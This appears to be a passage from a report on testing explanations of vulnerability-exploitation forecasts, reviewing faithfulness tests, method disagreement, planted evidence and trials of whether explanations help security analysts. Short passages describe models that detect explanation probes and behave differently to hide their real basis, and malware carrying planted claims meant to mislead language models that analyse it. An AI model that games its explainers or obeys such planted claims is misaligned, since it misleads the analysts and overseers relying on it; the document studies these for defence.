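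Removing features is a poor way to test explanations of low forecasts. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, because a harmless app usually stays harmless when features are removed. Most CVEs have low forecasts, and a vulnerability manager may well ask why a worrying flaw scored only 1%. To test an explanation of that score, the maintainer has to add a feature, such as exploit code, and see whether the forecast rises.

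Removing inputs can also create impossible cases. Version 3 of EPSS counted tweets about each CVE over the last 7, 30 and 90 days. If a test sets the 30-day count to zero but leaves 12 tweets in the 7-day count, the result is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the forecast may mean little. To avoid this, the test has to change all three counts together.

Ordinary LIME can generate network traffic that breaks protocol rules, such as a connection that doesn't use TCP but carries TCP flags. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) found that these impossible cases can reverse the verdict on whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They compared ordinary LIME with a version that follows the rules on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In five, a faithfulness score based on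 replacing the top-ranked features switched between positive and negative. They also changed how LIME samples its altered copies, so the result reflects both changes.

Which explanation method performs best can depend on the test. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) compared XSEC, their own self-explaining model, with a range of other methods on five security tasks. They used three tests: randomising the features named in the explanation, randomising all the other features, and copying the named features into a case from a different class. When they randomised the other features, XSEC did best on three of the five tasks. When they randomised the named features, Occlusion did best. That test probably favours Occlusion, which also builds its explanations by altering features and observing the output.

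### Repeat the explanation

An analyst who opens the same forecast twice should see the same reasons. Shreekumar and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP twice each with different random seeds and compared the ten highest-ranked features. Depending on the task, the average overlap was between 12% and 56% for LIME and between 17% and 77% for SHAP. A supplier could hide this variation by fixing the seed, but using more samples, or an exact method where one exists, would reduce it.

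A bad explanation can easily be repeatable too. A program that always gave the vendor as the main reason for a forecast would score 100% for repeatability. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' 12 comparisons, ordinary LIME named the same top features on every run, but the average overlap fell to 57.5% with the version that follows the rules of network traffic. The perfect scores depended on how LIME made its altered copies.

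A harder test changes the input slightly. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) notes that an explanation can change even when the prediction hardly does. This isn't always a fault. In version 1 of EPSS, the largest contribution to BlueKeep's score came from the product being Microsoft's (+2.44), just ahead of the ten references in its record (+2.42). An eleventh reference would raise the probability only from 95.2% to 95.6%, but the references would then contribute 2.51 and move into first place. Both explanations would be faithful, because they come straight from the equation. The maintainer should therefore compare the sizes of the contributions as well as their order.

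### Compare methods

If two methods explain the same forecast differently, at least one of them may be wrong. Warnecke and colleagues compared explanations of why a neural network flagged a code snippet that copies too much data into too little memory. Integrated Gradients highlighted one function call as a reason for the detection. LIME highlighted a different call and counted the first one as evidence against a flaw. All six methods tested on this network produced different lists of the ten most important features.

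El-Mahmoud and colleagues found similar disagreement between LIME and SHAP explanations of the same neural network. The correlation between the two feature rankings was −0.137, so a feature that ranked high on one list tended to rank slightly lower on the other.

Before treating a difference between two methods as an error, the maintainer should check that both use the same baseline and output scale. Methods can also agree and still be wrong. Two of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' methods had a correlation above 0.91 on several datasets, but both compared each case with the same kind of reference case, so a badly chosen reference could make both wrong in the same way.

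Warnecke and colleagues also trained imitations of two of the networks and explained those instead. About 70% of the imitation's top ten features matched the original's for one network, and about 55% for the other. A company that explains an imitation of EPSS should expect similar errors.

Expert judgment is a poor substitute for a second method. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) evaluates explanations by whether they fit the known mechanics of an attack, which tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model. Warnecke and colleagues found that their PDF detector relied partly on the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with security. An expert might reject that explanation as absurd, even though it revealed a fault in the training data.

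### Ask a reader to predict the model

Another approach is to test whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's forecasts. The reader sees a CVE and its forecast, then predicts what the model will forecast for a slightly changed version, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation describes the model, the reader's predictions should improve. They can also get worse. A reader who subtracts SHAP's 16 points for forum chatter from CVE-B's 40% will predict 24%, when the model gives 10%.

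In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed two such tests for written explanations of time-series forecasts. They used yearly data from three public collections, five forecasting models, and GPT-4 in place of a human reader. In the direct test, GPT-4 predicted the forecast from the past data and the explanation. An explanation can pass this test by revealing the forecast, for example by stating that the series will level off. In the synthetic test, GPT-4 therefore generated a new series to fit the explanation, then used the same explanation to predict the model's forecast for that series.

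Correct explanations beat no explanation in all 30 combinations of dataset, forecasting model and test, but explanations of a random forecast also did so in 28 of them. In the direct test on tourism data with one model, the prediction error was 0.455 without an explanation, 0.341 with an explanation of a random forecast and 0.291 with the correct one. About 70% of the improvement therefore came without any information about the real forecast. This is probably because the explanations also described the past data, which helps to predict almost any forecast.

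A supplier should include the same kind of control, such as showing some readers an explanation for a different CVE. It should also use human readers where it can. In Aksu and colleagues' study, Cohen's kappa for agreement between the automated tests and people was 0.42 for one part and 0.58 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to language models that explain their own answers. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, none about security. They measured the result with this formula:

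normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has corrected a third of the errors, a gain of 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so the benefit did not come just from having more text to read.

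Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight and kill four men, or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results give some support to having a language model explain its own forecasts of exploitation, but they also suggest that an analyst should not rely on a single explanation. To work for forecasts, the test would have to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If a model's forecast rises from 2% to 10%, its yes-or-no answer is still "no", so an explanation that omits the reason for the rise would not score any lower.

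### Why the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a different explanation scores best on each of three reasonable tests. The version below uses the paper's numbers with invented features.

A model gives a CVE a 20% chance of exploitation. Without the exploit code the forecast would be 8%, without the forum posts 17%, without the news reports 18%, and without the references 19%. Three explanations attribute the forecast to these inputs as follows.

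| | Exploit code | Forum posts | News reports | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation X | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation Y | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Explanation Z | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

One test compares each feature's contribution with the fall in the forecast when only that feature is missing, and averages the squared differences. Of the other two tests, one keeps only the two features with the largest contributions, and the other removes them.

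| | Average squared difference (lower is better) | Forecast with only the top two (higher is better) | Forecast without the top two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation X | **0** | 1% | 6% |
| Explanation Y | 25.5 | **7%** | 5% |
| Explanation Z | 28 | 6% | **1%** |

These tests can disagree without any measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they check different claims, because "accurately describes the model" does not specify what an explanation means. A list of two features could mean that the forecast depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The researchers find that eight published tests differ in which changes they make to the input, what they count as a good response from the model, and how they combine the results.

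The right test therefore depends on how someone will use the explanation. A vulnerability manager who suspects that the exploit code is fake needs explanation X, which shows that the forecast would fall by 12 points without it. The other two explanations would lead her to expect a fall of only 2 points. A model maintainer who worries that the news and reference feeds might fail together would learn more from explanation Z, because losing both would cut the forecast to 1%.

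Removing one feature at a time can miss the effect of redundant features. Suppose a model raises a forecast if exploit code appears on either of two websites, and the code appears on both. Removing either signal alone doesn't change the forecast, so the test would show no effect for either. The maintainer has to remove both at once to see the effect.

With so many tests available, a supplier could try several and publish the one its product passed. A buyer can prevent this by choosing the test, the neutral values and the number of features before seeing any results.

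### Can an explanation be completely faithful?

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, May 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. The proof defines each condition precisely.

- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input, averaged over all cases. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity.
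- **Performance** is perplexity, which is lower when the AI gives the right output a higher probability. Its logarithm is roughly the amount of extra information needed to pick out the right output with the AI's help.
- **Interpretability** requires the explanation to be short. A short explanation can still be incomprehensible, but nobody can absorb an enormously long one.
- **Complete faithfulness** means that a program could use the explanation to calculate the AI's output probabilities for every input, as precisely as anyone wants.

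Apart from some comparatively small terms, these quantities obey an inequality:

log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity

A completely faithful explanation can replace the AI. Adding the information that resolves the AI's uncertainty gives a program that produces the right output, and this program can't be shorter than the shortest one that does so. If the shortest such program averages 10,000 bits and a good AI leaves 1,000 of them uncertain, the explanation must be at least about 9,000 bits long.

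The proof concerns only explanations that capture the model's *entire* behaviour, so many useful explanations are still possible. An explanation of a single forecast, such as "Without the forum posts, this forecast would be 10%", can be exactly right. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and they also accept using simpler substitute models.

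The inequality also sets no meaningful minimum length for a yes-or-no event. Whether attackers exploit a particular CVE takes only about one bit to record, so the complexity is tiny. Version 1 of EPSS fits on a page and is its own completely faithful explanation. Version 3 is hard to explain because of its 1,477 features and deep trees, but the proof does not show that every accurate model must be built that way. A supplier can't use the proof to excuse an explanation that fails a removal test.

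### Check each sentence against the record

A written explanation can misrepresent the model even when the contributions it is based on are faithful. To check the text, someone splits it into individual claims and looks for the audit trail entry that supports each one. The entry has to match the claim's meaning as well as its number. For CVE-B, the claim "Forum posts added 4 percentage points" is wrong even though "4%" appears in the record, because that figure is the forecast without exploit code.

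This mistake may be common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in research papers written by AI agents, a subject outside security. In its test set, 127 of the numbers appeared somewhere in the agents' records, but only 94 (74%) could be traced to an entry that supported the claim. Combining a rule-based checker with a language model worked much better. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were supported. However, they found only 54% of the supported claims, so failing the check did not show that a claim was false, and a person would have had to review the claims that failed.

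*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested a system closer to a forecasting tool, although it also falls outside security. The system detects AI-written text using boosted trees, the same type of model as recent versions of EPSS, and a language model turns the SHAP values into a short explanation. The SHAP values added up to the detector's output almost exactly. This check helps catch software errors, but values that credit the wrong features could add up just as well.

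Two other language models, Gemma and Qwen, judged 500 of these explanations against the SHAP values and other evidence. Gemma rated 98.6% faithful and Qwen 94.5%. They gave the same overall verdict 93.8% of the time, close to the 93% or so expected if each had approved explanations at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.10. It was also low for each of the five individual criteria, from 0.10 to 0.39.

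Going by the published percentages, Gemma rejected seven of the 454 explanations that both models assessed and Qwen rejected 25, but they both rejected only two. Qwen's verdicts on the other 46 were unreadable. The results are decent evidence that most of the explanations were accurate, but they don't show that either judge can find the inaccurate ones. A supplier can test this by planting errors in some explanations and counting how many the judge catches.

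People can also do this checking, though it takes effort. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers compared 420 explanations of source code with the code. They rated 98% and 99.5% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, but only 58% and 66% of those from a smaller DeepSeek model. The reviewers were checking claims about the code, so even a perfect score would not show that an explanation described why a detector had flagged the code.

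A language model that checks a report may also be swayed by it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) addresses this by testing claims against the software itself, running the code where possible. Claims about a forecast can be tested similarly by rerunning the model. If, according to the explanation, the forecast would be 10% without the forum posts, a program can remove the posts, rerun the model and compare the new forecast with that figure.

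Checking sentences also cannot reveal what the text omits. *DeepFaith* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI-written summaries of security incidents often left out key details. The checker therefore also has to start from the largest contributions in the record and confirm that the text mentions each one.

### Planted evidence

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead the analyst, because attackers can influence the data. Suppose someone fills a forum with false posts about CVE-B, and the model's forecast rises from 10% to 40%. The explanation "Forum posts raised the forecast from 10% to 40%" is faithful to the model, and removing the posts would confirm that, but the forecast itself is misleading.

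Fake exploit code can have the same effect. An attacker might want defenders to chase the wrong flaw, or to get so many false warnings that they stop paying attention. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could manipulate EPSS through sources such as GitHub and Twitter. For version 3, they did not validate tweets or filter out automated accounts. They knew of no such manipulation and expected the large number of sources to limit the effect of any single source. They also say attackers might target flaws because their scores are low, which would make forecasts misleading even without false data.

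Many sources help less if they copy one another, because a single piece of fake exploit code can then count as several signals. People can't be relied on to spot fakes either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake threat reports as real ones. The review found no published system that combined fact-checking across sources, records of where information came from and detection of hostile content.

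Provenance checks examine where evidence came from and whether anyone has altered it. Each has limits.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a digital signature or account | Someone posing as a vendor or researcher | A stolen account, or an owner who lies |
| Keep a dated copy of each item | Later changes, or evidence that appeared after the forecast | A post that was false from the start |
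| Trace copies to their origin | Ten accounts repeating the same post | A group whose members each write their own |
| Run exploit code on an isolated machine | Code that does not work | Working code that no attacker plans to use |

*ALIBI* (2026) studies malware that contains false claims about who made it, planted to mislead language models that analyse it. Warning the model about such claims halved the attack's success rate, but many attempts still succeeded. The paper proposes that separate software check each claim and label it "verified", "unverified" or "contradicted", rather than relying on the language model to guess. An explanation of a forecast could label each item of evidence in the same way.

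Manipulation can also target the explanation itself. Warnecke and colleagues describe research in which a model detected the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP create and behaved differently on them, which hid the real basis for its predictions. A dishonest supplier could do this to conceal that its forecasts depend on something a buyer would object to. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this trick fails if the explanation method uses only inputs that obey a stated set of rules and the model behaves normally on all such inputs. But the protection depends on the quality of the rules, because an input can obey them all and still look nothing like a real case.

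An analyst's most practical defence against planted evidence is to see how much the forecast depends on unverified evidence. For CVE-B, the explanation could read "40%, or 10% without the three unverified forum posts." The vulnerability manager can then decide whether 10% would be enough to act on. Automatically excluding all unverified posts would be a mistake, because real attackers post anonymously too.

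## Testing whether the explanation helps

An analyst can read a faithful explanation and still make the same decision she would have made without it, or a worse one. A test of whether the explanation helps therefore has to compare the decisions analysts make with and without it. Many studies also ask whether analysts trust the system more, but the answer can be misleading.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

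In a hypothetical trial, analysts judge 100 outputs from a system, of which 70 are sound and 30 are not. One group of analysts sees only the outputs, and a similar group also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs accepted | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Unsound outputs accepted | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| All outputs accepted | 68 | 81 |
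| Correct decisions | 74 | 75 |

With explanations, the analysts made seven more correct decisions on sound outputs and six fewer on unsound ones, a net gain of only one. Yet a supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations raised acceptance from 68% to 81%, and a survey would probably show that trust rose too.

The goal should be appropriate reliance, which means that analysts accept sound outputs and reject unsound ones. A trial can measure this only if it includes both kinds of output and counts them separately.

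Whether these explanations help also depends on how often the system is right. They raise acceptance of sound outputs by 10 percentage points and of unsound outputs by 20, so they improve decisions only if more than two-thirds of the outputs are sound. If 90% were sound, the share of correct decisions would rise from 78% to 85%. If half were sound, it would fall from 70% to 65%. Only ten of DARKMENTION's 32 email warnings for July 2017 were right. If analysts accepted right and wrong warnings at the rates in the table, explanations would reduce their correct decisions from about 21 to about 18.

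Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Without explanations, the analysts in the invented trial reject 14 sound outputs and accept 12 unsound ones. With explanations, they reject seven and accept 18. If accepting an unsound output does twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the explanations raise the total harm from 38 units to 43. If rejecting a sound output does ten times as much harm as accepting an unsound one, the explanations reduce the total from 152 units to 88. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how different ways of showing trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

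### An experiment with security knowledge

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 139 people who used AI support to make decisions about blocking malicious internet domains. Different participants worked under different conditions. The researchers measured trust, usability, perceived workload and how well participants performed the task with the AI.

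Participants with security knowledge reported lower trust after working with explanations. The explanations did not increase their perceived workload, but they did not improve performance either. Participants' comments suggested that they applied their own criteria and that seeing the AI's boundary between good and bad domains may have added ambiguity.

If an AI is often wrong, a good explanation should make people more sceptical of it, but their decisions should then improve. Performance could stay flat if readers rejected more bad recommendations and roughly as many more good ones, which would be the reverse of the invented trial.

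A domain already exists, so an analyst can look up who registered it and what it hosts, whereas a forecast gives her less to examine. But vulnerability managers also have firm ideas about which flaws attackers like, so they may well react the same way when a model's reasons differ from their own.

### How large is the average effect?

The result from Roch and colleagues fits a wider pattern. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people classified things with a machine's help. Haag expressed the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary.

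| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit came from the AI's output, not from the explanation. If analysts are right 74% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would raise their accuracy by 0.9 points, about as much as in the invented trial. The better-run studies found an even smaller effect, with an interval that includes zero.

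A supplier can exploit the difference between the first two rows by comparing analysts who have its forecasts and explanations with analysts who have neither. It will probably find a large improvement, and can credit the explanations for gains that came from the forecasts. The fair comparison is with analysts who see the same forecasts without explanations.

The averages also show how hard it is to settle the matter with one experiment. With two groups of about 70 people, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 would take about 1,900 people in each group. So a trial the size of Roch and colleagues' could miss a small benefit, though it would probably detect the larger improvements that suppliers tend to promise.

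### Sandia's deployment

An experiment can require people to look at an explanation, but a working SOC usually can't. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when Sandia National Laboratories gave an explanation tool to a team of 11 analysts. The team already used a classifier that labelled files as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used SHAP to list the ten features that had most influenced the label, with red bars for features typical of malicious files and green bars for those typical of benign ones.

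The researchers added click tracking to the existing software and took other data from its logs, so they could observe the analysts' work without interrupting it. They collected data for 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days after. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 to events, meaning they passed them on for deeper investigation.

Before they had the new tool, analysts opened an older form of explanation for two of nine events. Afterwards, they opened the new form for two of eight. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also sent the analysts a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, but only one completed it.

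The study has too little data to show whether explanations affected accuracy. Analysts opened the new explanation for only two events, and in one the classifier's label was "uncertain", so there was no verdict to accept or reject. The researchers also recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, which is different from whether they were right. One usable case of agreement can't support the abstract's claim that the tools did not improve the accuracy of decisions.

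Events for which analysts viewed an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the new tool was introduced and 724 minutes afterwards. Each average comes from two events, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day. Nyre-Yu and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be reliable.

Even the rate of use is uncertain, since two openings in eight events are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 7% to 59%. The analysis also focused on the 17 promoted events, which would not include any case where an explanation helped an analyst recognise and close a false alarm.

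The deployment is more informative about why analysts did not look at the explanations. Their main screen showed the classifier's label, but the explanation was in a separate program, inside a panel they had to expand. Some analysts also missed the researchers' day of training. More fundamentally, the analysts already had the file and other sources they knew how to use. Checking why one detector had flagged a file was not part of their job, and often not the quickest way to decide what the file was.

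### Who wanted the explanations?

At Sandia, model maintainers were more interested in explanations. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three people who built, monitored or supported the classifier. Their work included finding its mistakes and deciding which files to add to its training data. They could use an explanation to spot signs that the model relied on a poor feature or lacked a useful one.

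All three said that the tool needed to show the model's confidence, and that they could hardly evaluate an output without it. The interviews also showed that readers needed the sums for and against "malicious" to see whether the decision was close, because the ten listed features made up only a small part of the total. Names such as "email to domain other" needed definitions, and readers wanted to see what in the file had triggered a feature without switching to another program.

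The same changes would suit a forecast. A maintainer who sees that forum posts raised a probability needs the final probability, the total effect of the features the list leaves out, and a link to the posts. Three people in one organisation are a small sample, but their requests follow closely from their work.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the researchers' studies suggested that analysts tended to agree with the model. If the maintainer uses the analysts' verdicts to correct the model, some of its mistakes may be fed back to it as confirmed facts. Sensors can later record what attackers did, which partly protects forecasts from this problem. A forecast that a SOC will detect an attack is less protected, because the analysts who read the forecast also decide what counts as a detection.

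### A more favourable experiment

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports much better results. Its sole author is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security.

Participants saw an AI's recommendations as they sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each person handled 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation. The first style showed the AI's confidence as a bar. The second gave a reason in two or three sentences. The third gave a counterfactual, such as that the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. The fourth, a hybrid, showed the confidence bar first and let participants open a written reason.

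| | Confidence bar | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Participants made 96 decisions with each style, and got about 79 right with the hybrid and about 62 with the confidence bar. The hybrid took less than a second longer per alert. This is encouraging, particularly because a confidence bar is close to showing a probability alone, although hovering over it also showed how hypothetical changes in the data would affect the confidence. However, no participants worked without any explanation.

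Rajhans calls the paper's trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A general trust score can't show whether people rely on good recommendations and doubt bad ones, which is what calibrated trust means. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong, or give separate results for decisions on its right and wrong recommendations, but does report that novices tended to accept written reasons too readily.

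Participants changed their first judgement in 12% of cases with the bar and 23% with the hybrid. This suggests that they paid attention to the explanations, but the changes may have made their judgements better or worse. Rajhans recommends caution because the sample was small and the tasks were simulated. A replication would be more convincing if it were run by researchers without a product to sell and included a group that saw only a plain probability.

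### When explanations make bad outputs more persuasive

Two experiments outside security measured reliance more directly. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was. Three estimates were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations.

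The explanations made little difference when the estimates were accurate. When the estimates were too low, participants who saw explanations stayed closer to them than those who didn't, although the researchers had expected explanations to help participants notice a mismatch with the CV.

This experiment resembles forecasting because participants gave their own number instead of having to accept or reject an estimate. A threat intelligence analyst can likewise see a forecast of 40%, suspect that some of the forum posts are fake, and settle on 25%. But she may find errors harder to catch than these participants did, because she has nothing like a complete CV to check the forecast against.

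In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. The researchers compared each person's first judgement, the AI's recommendation and the final decision to count how often the AI led people to correct a wrong first judgement and how often it led them to change a right one to a wrong one.

Explanations had opposing effects on the spoiled decisions. Other things being equal, participants who found the AI more transparent adopted fewer wrong recommendations. But they also tended to believe more strongly that the AI was competent and to give it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with adopting more wrong recommendations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on the corrected decisions. They assigned explanations to participants but only measured their attitudes toward the AI, so the evidence for each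 step in the chain is weaker than a direct comparison of the two groups.

Readers may also respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, as the simulated readers in Lukassen and colleagues' study of electricity forecasts seemed to do. The study also cites earlier work in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones. A satisfaction survey would therefore fail to distinguish the two.

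But their own test of estimating a forecast's error does not rule out a useful benefit. The 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer with the written explanation ran from 0.47 to 1.48 times the odds without it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in so many ways that nobody can assign the difference to a single cause. Still, they suggest what to look for.

The task matters because some explanations give readers facts they can check. In *I Don’t Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021) asked 153 people to judge whether web addresses were safe. Participants were right 93% of the time with a full report on the address, 83% with a summary and 65% with only the domain name highlighted. The report described the address itself, so it could help even readers who had no interest in how a model worked. For a forecast,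 the nearest equivalent is evidence about the flaw, such as whether exploit code exists and whether anyone has tested it. A list of SHAP values describes the model, so readers must still work out how it relates to the threat.

Expertise may explain part of the contrast with Roch and colleagues. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) tested generic phishing warnings against warnings with reasons on 150 people. The reasons made people more accurate, even on later messages without warnings, and most helped those with the least security knowledge. They taught participants facts that an analyst already knows. A new member of a SOC might benefit from an explanation that her senior colleagues find useless or distracting.

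**Format** includes whether to recommend an answer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that selects relevant information about an alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, without naming an answer. In a test with 13 people who were not SOC analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The improvement may have come from the selection of information and not from the explanations. By contrast, Haag found no clear difference between lists of influential features, examples and counterfactuals, which suggests that the type of explanation matters less than whether it suits the task.

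Wording may also affect how much analysts rely on a forecast. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that participants in a simulated SOC accepted assertive recommendations more readily than cautious ones. They also report that participants who met errors early stayed sceptical even after the system improved. But they give no sample size or statistical tests, and they say everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have met errors early. Both ideas are worth testing, but the paper is weak evidence for them.

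Sandia's tool required analysts to leave their main screen to read something they did not need for the task, whereas the assistant that Banstola and colleagues built put its evidence into the report that analysts had to file anyway. The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its most frequent users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on an alert. The true saving could be considerably smaller, because the researchers compared recorded times with analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, and because analysts chose which alerts to give to the assistant. Even so, most of the reports that analysts filed with its help kept at least some of its text.

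An explanation is most likely to help when the reader can check the main evidence, does not already know it, and sees it where she makes the decision. The vulnerability manager with untested exploit code is a good example. An explanation is less likely to help a senior analyst who receives a forecast based on hundreds of weak signals, because she can neither check them quickly nor tell which of them matter.

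### Designing a trial for forecasts

None of these experiments tested people on cyber forecasts. A company can use past forecasts with known outcomes to test whether explanations help its own staff, without waiting months for results.

1. Choose one decision, such as whether to fix a flaw tonight or wait for the next maintenance period.
2. Select past forecasts and save the evidence that existed when each one appeared.
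3. Include forecasts with known faults, and work out what the probability should have been.
4. Show each analyst half of the forecasts as a probability alone and half with an explanation. Give a second group the reverse.
5. Record each analyst's decision, her own estimate of the probability, and the time she took.
6. Compare the results separately for sound and faulty forecasts.

The second step needs care because analysts may recognise a famous flaw such as BlueKeep and remember what happened, and a web search would reveal the outcome of less famous ones. The organisers can replace the identifiers, supply dated copies of the evidence instead of web access, and drop any answer from an analyst who recognised the case.

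A forecast is faulty if it depended on a broken data feed, planted posts or fake exploit code, or if it came from a model used outside its limits. It is not faulty just because the event did not happen. The model maintainer can correct the input and run the model again. If removing the planted posts about CVE-B lowers its forecast from 40% to 10%, and the company acts urgently above 20%, the right decision is to wait. The test should also include faults that make the forecast too low, such as a failed feed that cuts a 30% forecast to 2%. Otherwise, analysts may learn to distrust only high numbers.

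Judging decisions against these corrected probabilities is fair because the outcome of one case is weak evidence of whether the decision was right. An analyst who acted on a sound 40% forecast was right to do so even if no attack followed. The organisers can also use the Brier score to compare the analysts' own estimates with the outcomes, but they will need many more cases for a reliable comparison.

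Both formats should show the same probability, time window and usual rate. Otherwise, a benefit from adding the usual rate will look like a benefit of the explanation. If there are enough analysts, a third group can see a placebo of the same length as the real explanation, such as a general description of the model. If the placebo helps as much as the real explanation, the supplier's reasons add nothing.

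The organisers should randomise the order of the forecasts, in case early mistakes have a lasting effect on trust. If analysts give a first judgement before seeing the forecast, the organisers can count corrected and spoiled decisions, as Matschak and colleagues did. But this also makes analysts think for themselves first, which may reduce over-reliance. A company should ask for a first judgement in the trial only if it intends to do the same at work, or ask for one in a random half of the cases and check whether this changes the results.

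### How many decisions are enough?

The number of decisions the test needs depends on the difference the company wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 74% to 84%, the company needs about 260 decisions in each format. For a rise from 74% to 75%, it needs about 30,000 in each. Analysts at Sandia opened the new explanation for two events in 43 days. At that rate, collecting 260 such cases would take about 15 years.

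Analyzing sound and faulty forecasts separately takes fewer decisions if the effects are as large as in the invented trial. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in acceptance of sound forecasts takes about 200 decisions in each format, and detecting a rise from 40% to 60% for faulty ones takes about 95. A trial with 25 analysts and 26 forecasts, ten of them faulty, would provide 200 sound and 125 faulty cases in each format. These numbers are rough minimums because decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another. A small company could join with others, or run a smaller trial that would detect only large effects.

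Such a trial contains far more faulty forecasts than normal work, so its overall accuracy can be misleading. The next table applies the acceptance rates from the invented trial.

| | Probability alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts accepted | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Faulty forecasts accepted | 50 of 125 | 75 of 125 |
| Correct decisions in the trial | 72% | 71% |
| Correct decisions if 5% of forecasts are faulty | 79% | 87.5% |

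Across the whole trial, the explanation makes decisions slightly worse, but it would improve them considerably in a workplace where only 5% of forecasts are faulty. The company would still want to know about the 25 extra mistakes on faulty forecasts, because an attacker who planted evidence would be trying to cause that kind of mistake.

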